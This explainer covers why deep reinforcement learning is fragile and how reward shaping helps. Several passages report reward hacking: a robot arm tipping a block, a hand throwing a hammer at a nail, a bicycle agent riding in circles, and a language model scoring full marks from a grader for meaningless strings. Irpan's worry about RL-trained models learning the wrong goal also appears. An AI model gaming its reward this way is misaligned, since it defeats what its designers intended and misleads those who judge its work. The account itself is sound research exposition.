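# The fragility of reinforcement learning and its reliance on reward shaping in training general agents

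## How reinforcement learning works and why the reward matters

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In supervised learning, a program studies examples that people have labelled with the right answer. An RL program instead tries something, receives a number, and has to work out from many such numbers which of its actions were worth repeating. Programs trained this way have surpassed humans at Go and at the video game Dota, and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, call the method a key component in improving large language models beyond their pretraining data. Almost all current work uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a deep neural network chooses the actions or makes predictions.

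### The basic terms

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for a simulated robot, the position and speed of every joint), chooses an action (a force at each joint) and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state. Often the agent sees only part of the state, as a camera shows only one side of a room, and also has to rely on earlier observations. An episode is a run of steps from start to end, such as one game or one attempt at a task.

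The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In deep RL it is usually a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. Training changes the policy, and the aim is the highest possible return, meaning the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

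The closer gamma is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards. Hafner and colleagues set it to 0.997 for their agent, Dreamer, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 74 per cent of its full value and one 1,000 steps away for 5 per cent.

A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its current policy. A state's value can differ greatly from its immediate reward. In chess, if the only reward is 1 for a win, every position before the last brings zero reward, but a position two moves from a forced checkmate has a value close to 1 for a competent player. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action in a state, as well as or instead of the value of the state. These action values are conventionally written as Q.

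### Two ways of learning

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. It runs the current policy and compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the agent could have expected from that state. The difference is the action's advantage. The method then changes the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it gathers new data with the updated policy. The advantages are noisy because a good action early in an episode can get a low score due to bad luck later on. Large weight changes are also risky because a policy damaged by one collects the next batch of data.

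*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to keep policy updates small. For each action in the data, PPO takes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes any gain from moving that ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. This is called clipping. With ε at 0.2, if a successful action had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, using a scale on which 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty on large changes. The negative average was mostly due to one task, a running robot, which scored far below a random policy.

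The other way is to estimate values and prefer the actions that lead to high ones. An algorithm could wait for the end of each episode and average the returns it has seen. Most algorithms bootstrap instead, which means that they correct an estimate with the help of a later estimate. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the correction is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the estimate for s is 10, the step brings a reward of 1, the estimate for s′ is 12 and gamma is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises from 10 to 10.18.

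Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the outcome, but it makes the estimates depend on one another. An error in V(s′) passes into V(s), and in a neural network, correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, possibly including the one used as the target. Dreamer's value network has this problem because it learns from targets that depend on its own predictions. Hafner and colleagues stabilize it by pulling its predictions towards those made with a slowly changing average of its past weights.

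In practice many algorithms do both. PPO, for instance, uses a learned value function to compute its advantages. These are the algorithms that come up most often in the debate over fragility:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns the value of each available action by bootstrapping and takes the action with the highest. It made its name on Atari games, where the agent has a short list of possible moves.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly, in clipped steps, on fresh data from the current policy.
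- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns action values and a policy together from stored experience, with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Researchers use it mainly for robot control.
- TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. At each step they search for a good short sequence of actions, and a value function covers what lies beyond the end of the plan.
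- Dreamer also learns a model of the environment, but uses it as a practice ground: the policy and the value function train on sequences that the model generates.

TD-MPC and Dreamer are model-based methods, which means they learn to predict what the environment will do next. DQN, PPO and SAC are model-free and learn from what happened without making such predictions. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on training language models, still starts from PPO's clipped objective.

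### Settings and chance

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses before training, unlike the network's weights, which training changes. The learning rate, gamma and PPO's ε are all hyperparameters. In tests by Schulman and colleagues, lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced the average score from 0.82 to 0.76, and raising ε to 0.3 reduced the score to 0.70. Changing this one setting had a mild effect, but a full algorithm has many settings, and values that suit one task can be poor for the next.

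The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the agent tries. When runs use the same code and hyperparameters but different seeds, differences in their results are due to chance. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on using language models to improve RL algorithms, the baseline DQN agent was trained with three seeds on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Its scores ranged from −31.6, a crash, to 180.0.

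Run-to-run variation is the spread of results across identically configured runs. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) lists network design, hyperparameters, randomness in the environment and hardware as sources of unequal results in RL, in addition to seeds. Chance can affect results more in RL than in supervised learning because an RL agent's own behaviour determines what data it sees, whereas the examples in supervised learning stay the same whatever the network does. The agent has to divide its time between exploration, trying actions whose worth it does not yet know, and exploitation, repeating what has worked. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay by the robotics researcher Irpan (2018), an agent that explores too much collects junk data and learns nothing, while one that exploits too early settles into a habit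 that is not the best one.

### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

The reward defines the task and is the agent's only indication of what its designer wants, so the form of the reward determines both what the agent ends up doing and whether it learns anything.

A sparse reward comes only when the task is done. A robot arm that has to put a red block on top of a blue one might receive 1 when the red block is in place and 0 at every other moment. A dense reward also gives better failed attempts more reward than worse ones, or rewards progress along the way. In HalfCheetah, a standard test with a simulated two-legged runner, the reward is the runner's speed, so even a clumsy shuffle forwards gets more reward than standing still.

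In reward shaping, a designer adds rewards to the task's own reward to guide learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical arrangement, in which the added rewards speed up learning while the original objective remains the measure of success. Writers often use "shaped" and "dense" interchangeably. Irpan, for example, calls HalfCheetah's reward shaped, although running fast is the whole task, so the speed term is not an added hint.

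An agent can collect the rewards added by shaping without doing the task. Irpan describes a case from a 2017 project on stacking Lego blocks with a robot arm. To encourage lifting, the researchers rewarded the agent according to the height of the red block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises the bottom face without lifting the block. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of shaping, does not change which policies are best, because the added reward is only the discounted change in a function of the state.

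### Why sparse rewards are hard: a combination lock

Because hints carry this risk, a designer might prefer to reward only success, but this makes learning difficult. For example, a lock might require 20 left-or-right choices in a row, with only one sequence that opens it. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the lock opens and nothing before that.

There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. Ten more choices would raise the average to more than a billion episodes. Until the first success, every episode has a return of zero, even one with 19 correct choices. During this stage no action shows an advantage over any other, a value function can learn only to predict zero, and a better policy update does not help.

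If the agent instead learned after each choice whether it was right, it would get each of the 20 choices wrong at most once and could open the lock by its second episode. A weaker hint would also work. If the agent learned only at the end of each episode how many choices had been right, it could change one choice at a time, see whether the count rose or fell, and open the lock by its twenty-first episode.

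The lock is an extreme case, since most real tasks have some regularity that an agent can exploit before its first full success. But it shows that the saving comes from the designer's knowledge. To write the step-by-step hints, the designer must already know the combination, or at least be able to recognise a right choice. Shaping puts that knowledge into the reward, and a different lock needs different hints.

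### Rewards for language models

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text (or the next command, for a model that works with tools), and the policy is the model itself. For many tasks the designer can use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the outcome. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run unit tests on a piece of code. The result then doesn't have to be judged by a person or by a second network that imitates a person's judgement.

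A verifiable reward can still be sparse. A check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else is as sparse as the lock's reward, even when reaching the answer takes thousands of words of reasoning. Rewarding the share of unit tests passed is denser, because it ranks incorrect programs by how many tests they pass.

A better starting policy improves the odds. An agent that starts with a 90 per cent chance of making each choice correctly opens the lock in about one episode out of eight, whereas the random agent needed a million episodes. Training then has successes to compare with failures, and GRPO, a relative of PPO common in language-model training, learns from such comparisons. Pretraining on large amounts of text can provide a better starting policy, but only for tasks that the text has prepared the model for.

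### The question of general agents

A general agent is one agent that handles many kinds of task, including new ones, without engineering for each. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, puts the aim in mathematical form as a single policy π with the highest expected reward, averaged over environments e and tasks g:

max over π of E₍e,g₎ [ Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The difficulty is that each task has its own reward function, as the subscript in r_g indicates. Zhu assumes these functions are given, but notes that designing them is an important engineering problem. A robot's reward may have to combine success with time, energy and safety. Zhu also warns that learning from scratch by trial and error may require too many resources to be practical.

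A general algorithm is a more modest goal than a general agent. One algorithm with one set of hyperparameters may learn a hundred tasks by producing a hundred separate agents, each able to do only one. Even a general algorithm has been hard to achieve. Hafner and colleagues call the brittleness of RL algorithms a bottleneck, because moving one to a sufficiently new kind of task, such as from video games to robots, takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power just to adjust the hyperparameters.

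Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce a general agent if every task needs its own hints and tuning. Some argue that it cannot be relied on to do so because deep RL is fragile by nature. Defenders of shaping reply that hints are sound as long as designers constrain or automate them. Other researchers expect better algorithms and richer environments to make simple rewards enough, and a fourth group argues that pretraining now serves the purpose shaping used to serve. They disagree mainly about how much identical training runs still differ, whether agents can learn from outcomes alone, what unintended behavior agents learn from imperfect rewards, and whether trained skill carries over to new tasks or the engineering has only moved elsewhere.

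## The view that deep reinforcement learning is fragile by nature

Pessimists think that deep RL fails because of the way it learns, and that hand-made rewards and patient tuning hide this in published successes. Irpan's 2018 essay is the best-known statement of their case. Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, told people who asked whether RL could solve their problem that it could not, and he thought this answer was right at least 70 per cent of the time. He was criticizing how deep RL had performed in practice and believed it could work given more time, so his claim was weaker than the claim that it is fragile by nature. Most readers agreed with his message, he reported three weeks later in *Blog Posts and Research Papers* (Irpan, 2018), but very few people had written about the problem.

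### The case in 2018

Irpan's simplest example is a pendulum that the agent must balance upright by applying a turning force. The agent observes three numbers and chooses one, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. Irpan trained ten agents with the same code and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed, and three failed to learn the task. Tanaka and Mahmood saw the same failure rate in 2026 when they ran PPO on a similar pendulum task.

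Failures like these make bugs hard to find. If a supervised program does no better than chance, the programmer can be fairly sure the code has a bug, but when an RL program fails in the same way, the cause may be a bug, poor hyperparameters or an unlucky seed. Irpan expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks. It took him six, even though he could ask the paper's first author for help.

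The essay also quotes an online comment by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Karpathy wrote that a flawed supervised learning program usually still produces something better than random, whereas RL "must be forced to work". He had needed about six weeks to get a policy-gradient method, written from scratch, to work half the time on a set of problems. Even with good tuning, he expected a bad policy in 30 per cent of runs.

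Another complaint was that deep reinforcement learning required too much experience. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed about 18 million frames per game, or about 83 hours of play, to match human scores on the median of 57 Atari games. Most people learn these games within minutes. Irpan attributed this to the algorithms' generality, since an algorithm that assumes nothing about its task has to learn from experience what a designer could have built in. He pointed to a 2012 system that controlled simulated robots without training by using the physics simulator to plan their movements.

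Irpan found that deep RL's successes at Go and some video games shared helpful conditions. Experience was easy to generate in almost unlimited amounts, the agent could often play against copies of itself, and the reward was clear or came quickly after each good action. Researchers had often simplified the task as well. For example, OpenAI's Dota bot at the time played only the opening phase of one-on-one games, with a single character. An agent meant for offices, homes and laboratories cannot count on these conditions.

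A failed training run matters less when it is easy to start another. If each run independently has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that five runs all fail is about 0.2 per cent, and the designer can keep the best policy. Irpan made a similar point about a hypothetical trading firm, which could train three agents and use whichever earned the most. But this approach requires a safe and affordable way to test the candidates, and it multiplies the computing needed for every experiment.

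### Where the instability comes from

Irpan's explanation is that early luck compounds because an RL agent generates its own training data. Suppose two runs start with slightly different random weights, and one happens to succeed early. The update makes the successful actions more probable, so the next batch of episodes contains more successes, which give the agent more to learn from. The other run has no successes to learn from, and it becomes less likely to find one as its exploration fades.

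Luck can have a large effect on training, even when every run uses the same code and settings. If a random policy succeeds on average once in 1,000 episodes, and the agent explores with that policy for its first 1,000 episodes, about 37 per cent of runs will finish that period without a single success.

An agent can also get stuck in a poor behaviour and fail to learn a better one. In one of Irpan's examples, the simulated runner HalfCheetah learned to move forwards by flipping onto its back. He guessed that the agent first discovered that falling forwards earned more reward than standing still, and then that pushing hard enough to flip over earned slightly more. By then, wriggling along on its back would have been easier to learn than getting up and running. In another failed run, a robot arm that should have reached for a target kept spinning because the agent's initial weights happened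 to produce very large forces. To escape, the agent would have had to try several braking actions in a row.

Both tasks had dense rewards, so frequent feedback does not always keep an agent from settling into poor behavior. Irpan considered this kind of failure much more common than reward hacking.

Value estimates bring a different kind of trouble, because their targets move as the network learns. Researchers use the term "deadly triad" for a combination that can make the estimates grow without limit: a neural network or other approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy data, which means data that a different policy collected. Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, contains a small example with one weight, w, and two states. The estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. If every reward is zero, the correct value of w is also zero. After a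 step from the first state to the second, the update is

w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With gamma at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, an initial error has grown about 2,200-fold.

Now suppose the episode ends after the second state. An update there has a target of zero and multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth. An agent learning from its current behaviour would make both updates equally often, so the error would shrink towards zero. If the agent instead learns from old data with many more steps from the first state than from the second, the error can keep growing.

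DQN and SAC have all three ingredients of the deadly triad, while PPO mostly avoids one of them, off-policy data. Yet Tanaka and Mahmood found less variation between runs with SAC than with PPO, the opposite of what we would expect if the triad were the main cause of unreliable training. Designers have also learned to limit the triad's effects, for instance with slowly changing averages like Dreamer's.

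Moving targets can also gradually erode a network's ability to learn, which researchers call plasticity loss. Some of its units stop responding to any input, and its weights may grow so large that further updates change little. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect outside RL by training networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. With standard training, performance on new tasks eventually fell to about the level of a linear model. In RL, even a single task can cause plasticity loss, because the data and the value targets change whenever the policy does. An agent may therefore find a good strategy too late to learn it well. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) found that periodically resetting part of the network, while keeping the stored experience, improved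 results.

The reward also carries very little information. A reward of 1 or 0 at the end of an episode carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is 0.08 bits per episode. By comparison, a label that assigns a picture to one of 1,000 classes can carry almost 10 bits.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". Suppose a language model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then raises the probability of everything in the three correct solutions, including any wrong turns before the answer. The same wrong turns also appear in failed solutions, so these errors tend to average out and the method can work, but it needs many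 attempts to separate useful steps from useless ones.

Rewarding each step would provide more information, but Karpathy said that nobody had a reliable way to automate partial credit. Developers can ask another language model to grade the steps, but the model being trained then finds weaknesses in the grader. He recalled a case in which solutions ending in a meaningless string of letters received full marks.

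Small details of the code can change the result. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes correcting a mistake in the network that predicted rewards. After the fix, the network's predictions were as accurate as before, but the agent could no longer learn. Irpan cites measurements by Henderson and colleagues in which multiplying the reward by a constant made a significant difference, although such scaling does not change which policy is best.

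Some of these causes support the claim that RL is fragile by nature better than others. An agent that learns by trial and error has to generate its own data, and a reward for the final outcome will always give little information about individual actions. The deadly triad, plasticity loss and sensitivity to code depend much more on particular networks and algorithms, which researchers can change. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. The pendulum failures of 2026 suggest that this was too optimistic about reliability, at least for a standard algorithm such as PPO.

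### How designers arrive at a reward

Instability makes the design of rewards slower, because a failed run may say nothing about the reward that the designer wanted to test. The robot arm that tipped over a Lego block shows how much detail a reward can need even for a short task. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one block and stack it on another. Their most detailed reward had these parts:

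- up to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first block;
- 0.125 when the fingers were in position around it;
- 0.25 when the arm had lifted it, rising towards 0.5 as the block neared its place on the second block;
- 1 when the blocks were stacked.

Irpan describes two ways to fix a loophole like the one that rewarded tipping. The designer can reward only the finished stack, which removes the loophole but often leaves the agent with no reward to learn from, or add terms and adjust their sizes until the agent behaves as intended. For example, rewarding only heights that the bottom face of a tipped block cannot reach would be enough to prevent tipping. Popov and colleagues also started some training episodes partway through the task, so the agent could practise the later stages before it had mastered the earlier ones.

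As with the combination lock, the people who gave the hints already knew the solution. The arm had to reach, grasp, lift and carry, in that order.

Fixing a reward can also cause a new failure. Irpan retells a colleague's account of a simulated robot hand that had to hammer in a nail. The first reward measured how far the nail had gone in, and the robot punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researcher then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

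In a survey published in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92 per cent of RL practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were suboptimal. The paper's experiments also showed that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm and its hyperparameters. A reward tuned for one algorithm may work badly with another, so changing the algorithm can mean redesigning the reward.

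Booth and colleagues also observed that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each state, although the agent maximizes total reward over an episode. For example, a designer might give a reward of 0.5 for every step on which the arm holds a block above the stack, and 1 for placing it, which ends the episode. Placing the block looks better, but holding it above the stack for ten steps earns a total of 5.

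A more recent account shows that adjusting rewards still takes a lot of work. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, Elle Miller (2026), a doctoral student who trains robot hands and arms, calls rewards the hardest part of RL and describes spending months adjusting them. Miller's first project took nine months of preparation and another nine of work, with nearly 7,000 training runs. In Miller's experience, most robotics tasks need carefully designed dense rewards, and a reward with 15 terms probably won't transfer to other tasks.

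Other parts of Miller's account weaken the pessimists' case. Miller changed the reward for one basic task for weeks without success, until an automated search found hyperparameters that worked. Some of the reward shaping in published projects may also be making up for poor hyperparameters. Miller can now iterate on new tasks within a day, which suggests that experience and reusable code reduce the labour per task. However, this is one researcher's experience on related tasks, and a designer who moved to a very different field might have to start again.

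### What Irpan and Karpathy have said since

Both critics have changed what they emphasize as RL has moved from untrained networks to language models. In his January 2024 post on AI timelines, Irpan recalled defending deep RL from scratch as a useful way to compare algorithms, though an insane way to solve problems. He had expected researchers to eventually apply RL to models already trained by other means, and by 2024 they were. People working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects human preferences, told him that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data were good.

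This is evidence against fragility by nature, since the agent still learned from its own attempts and a reward. But RLHF required relatively little of RL. Irpan's December 2024 post on OpenAI's o1 model attributed much of RLHF's success to a penalty that kept the model close to its supervised starting point, and to developers wanting shallow changes. o1 belonged to a newer kind of model that relies more on RL, and he worried about what such training would teach. He guessed that a system trained mainly by supervised learning was 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned with its designers' intentions than an equally capable one trained mainly by RL and search. His concern had shifted from agents that learn nothing to capable agents that learn the wrong goal, and in August 2026 he wrote that model misbehaviour "does not feel handled" (Irpan, 2026).

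Karpathy now regards the early focus on games as a misstep. He told Patel that his own project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, had come far too early because an untrained agent pressing keys at random almost never reached a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model has to come first. He still called RL terrible, but said that imitation, the earlier method, was much worse.

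The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports similarly mixed views. Karpathy distrusted reward functions because he considered them easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. But he expected RL fine-tuning to keep growing, and saw promise in environments where models can act and observe the consequences. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, he described RL with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of language-model training. Models trained this way had developed strategies that looked like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

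### From hand-made rewards to the limits of generality

Unreliable training is expensive, but it does not by itself rule out a general agent. The pessimists' argument against generality depends mainly on the designer's role in the reward. It has five premises, and each rival view denies at least one of them:

1. On hard tasks, an agent that gets a reward only for success learns too little, so someone has to shape the reward. Researchers who trust in better algorithms and richer environments deny this. They expect agents to find their own way to a first success, or to reach it through a series of easier tasks.
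2. A shaped reward contains knowledge of the solution, and the agent depends on that knowledge being right. Defenders of potential-based shaping accept that hints contain knowledge but deny that errors in them must corrupt the result. A bad hint of this kind can slow learning down, but it leaves the best policies unchanged.
3. The human labour grows with the number of tasks. Supporters of automated shaping deny this, because a program could write and test the rewards.
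4. Skill from tasks with hand-made rewards does not carry over far enough to other tasks. Supporters of richer environments expect that enough variety in training will make it carry over.
5. A general agent will meet tasks for which nobody has prepared it. Those who rely on pretraining reply that a model trained on large amounts of text is already partly prepared for many tasks that its developers never considered.

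If all five premises hold, an agent that depends on shaped rewards cannot be general. The premise about growing labour would not establish this by itself. At one week of work per reward, 1,000 tasks would take about 19 person-years, which a large company could afford, but it could not design rewards for tasks that nobody has foreseen.

The premise about skill transfer is therefore crucial. An agent needs a reward while learning but can use what it has learned without one. If training on 1,000 tasks gave it skills that also worked on the next 1,000, the work on the original rewards would be part of development and would not limit what the agent could do.

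## The view that shaping is sound if it is constrained or automated

Defenders of reward shaping accept that a carelessly designed shaping reward can ruin training, but they think designers can still use shaping if they restrict themselves to potential-based shaping or have a program write and test the rewards. In recent research, that program is usually a language model.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

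The standard example of a careless hint comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it earned a reward for moving closer to the goal but received no penalty for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned reward on the stretch towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

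A line of three positions is enough to reproduce the failure. The agent starts at S0, can move back and forth between S0 and S1, and can step from S1 to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor gamma is 0.9. The direct route takes two steps, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from S0 to S1. The direct route is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But an agent that moves back and forth for ever collects the bonus on every second step, and its return is

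3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

The best policy now never reaches the goal. A bonus below about 2.1 would have been harmless here, but that limit depends on gamma, the final reward and the length of the loop, and the designer of a real task rarely knows all the loops.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no such calculation. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

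F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent usually earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state, and it is penalized for moving back. The theorem is that adding these bonuses and penalties does not change which policies are best, whatever function of the state the designer chooses for Φ.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T:

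[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do all the other terms between the first and the last (a telescoping sum). The last term vanishes if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

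In the line of three positions, suppose S0 has a potential of 0, S1 of 3 and the goal of 0. The rewards and returns are then as follows:

| | Task reward only | Bonus of 3 | Potentials 0, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from S0 to S1 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Move from S1 back to S0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Move from S1 to the goal | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Return for going straight to the goal | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Return for looping for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

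The agent still receives a bonus for its first step, but going back takes away exactly that amount, after discounting. The theorem only rules out a net gain over a whole loop. As Bahrpeyma points out, single moves around the loop can still earn a positive bonus.

Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal because every return shifts by the same amount. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the optimal policy.

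Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other rule for rewarding moves between states can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environment. Such a rule may still be safe in a particular environment, as the bonus below 2.1 was, but the designer has to know something about that environment to be sure.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on humanoid robots, explains that an ordinary shaped reward gives the agent credit for the current level of the potential at every step, while a potential-based reward gives credit for improvement. In the earlier block-stacking example, the agent got more reward from holding the block above the stack, at 0.5 a step, than from placing it. If that position instead had a potential of 0.5, the agent would receive the credit once, on arrival, and a small penalty for each further step of holding.

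The converse also matters for agents built from language models. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, trained a controller that decides when a language model should look something up, draft, check, revise or submit its work. They proved that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking, can make unnecessary checks part of the best policy. They therefore used no hints and trained only on the quality of the finished work, which rose by 10.0 percentage points on coding tasks.

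### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, explains what potential-based shaping does to a learner. It compares two agents that store a separate value for each action in each state. One starts with all its values at zero and receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but starts with the value of every action in state s set to Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

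The first move in the line shows why. The shaped agent goes from S0 to S1, receives a bonus of 2.7 and expects no further reward, so its estimate for that move was 2.7 too low. The other agent receives no reward, but it already values S1 at 3, which is 2.7 after discounting by 0.9, so it makes the same correction.

The two agents' values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, so under these rules the two agents behave identically. A potential is therefore an initial guess about the value of each state, and experience gradually overwrites it. A bad potential does no permanent harm to such an agent, but it can slow learning a great deal.

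Learning time depends partly on how optimistic the agent's initial values are. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something new whenever an action turns out worse than expected. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), shaping has no direct effect on learning speed for agents that usually take the highest-valued action and sometimes a random one. Their learning speed depends instead on how optimistic their initial values are compared with the potential.

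Even a perfect potential depends on the starting values. The ideal Φ is V*, the true value of each state under the best policy. In the line, V* is 9 at S0, 10 at S1, and 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. With these potentials, each step of the direct route brings a total reward of 0, and the step back brings −1.9. The agent learns immediately whether an action was right, without having to look ahead.

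But in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed on a 25-by-25 grid that agents can fail to exploit this. If all action values start at zero, a correct action yields zero and looks no better than an untried one, so the agent tries the wrong actions too. If the values start slightly below zero, a correct action looks better than the untried ones as soon as the agent takes it. Slightly pessimistic starting values therefore work better for an agent with a perfect guide, although optimistic values help an agent that has to search.

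### What a good potential saves

The theorem guarantees that a hint does not change the best policies, but not that it helps. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses when such a hint reduces the experience an agent needs. In the worst case, even the best general method of exploration has to visit every state at least once. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and, without a hint, has to explore in both directions. If the hint gives higher estimated values to states on the goal's side, the agent can ignore the other half.

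The analysis assumes that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ of the true values, such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state, for some factor β of at least 1. The agent counts how often it has tried each action and gives itself a bonus for rare ones. Gupta and colleagues changed this standard method in two ways. They scaled the bonus by Ṽ, so that unpromising states attract less exploration, and they capped every learned value at βṼ, so that the agent soon drops states that cannot be worth visiting.

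They measured the result by regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over training compared with the best policy. The fastest-growing part of the regret now depends on the states that Ṽ could not rule out, instead of all the states. In a large environment with a good estimate, those states can be a small fraction of the total. The method still works if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, and the agent can work out a suitable β during training. But Ṽ must not be zero in a state with a positive true value, because no multiple of zero is high enough and a cap at zero would lead the agent to dismiss a state it needs.

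This method never adds the 1999 formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward. Its results therefore show how much a rough estimate of values helps, but not that the formula produces that benefit. The method also has to count visits to separate states, which is impossible when the state is a camera image.

Ng and colleagues tested their formula in grid worlds, which Klassen's slides describe. The agent had to cross a grid from corner to corner, with a reward of −1 for each step, and each attempted move went in a random direction one time in five. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential, which is a worse estimate. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Such potentials substantially reduced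 learning time, although they did not specify a route.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof holds only if the last term of the sum is zero, so the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. Suppose the agent in the line can also step from S1 into a ditch, which ends the episode without a reward. The designer sets the goal's potential to 0 but the ditch's to 12, because the ditch is close to the goal. Going into the ditch is then worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, more than the 9 for reaching the goal. Bahrpeyma warns that a potential learned by a neural network is not guaranteed to be zero at the end of an episode unless the programmer sets it to zero.

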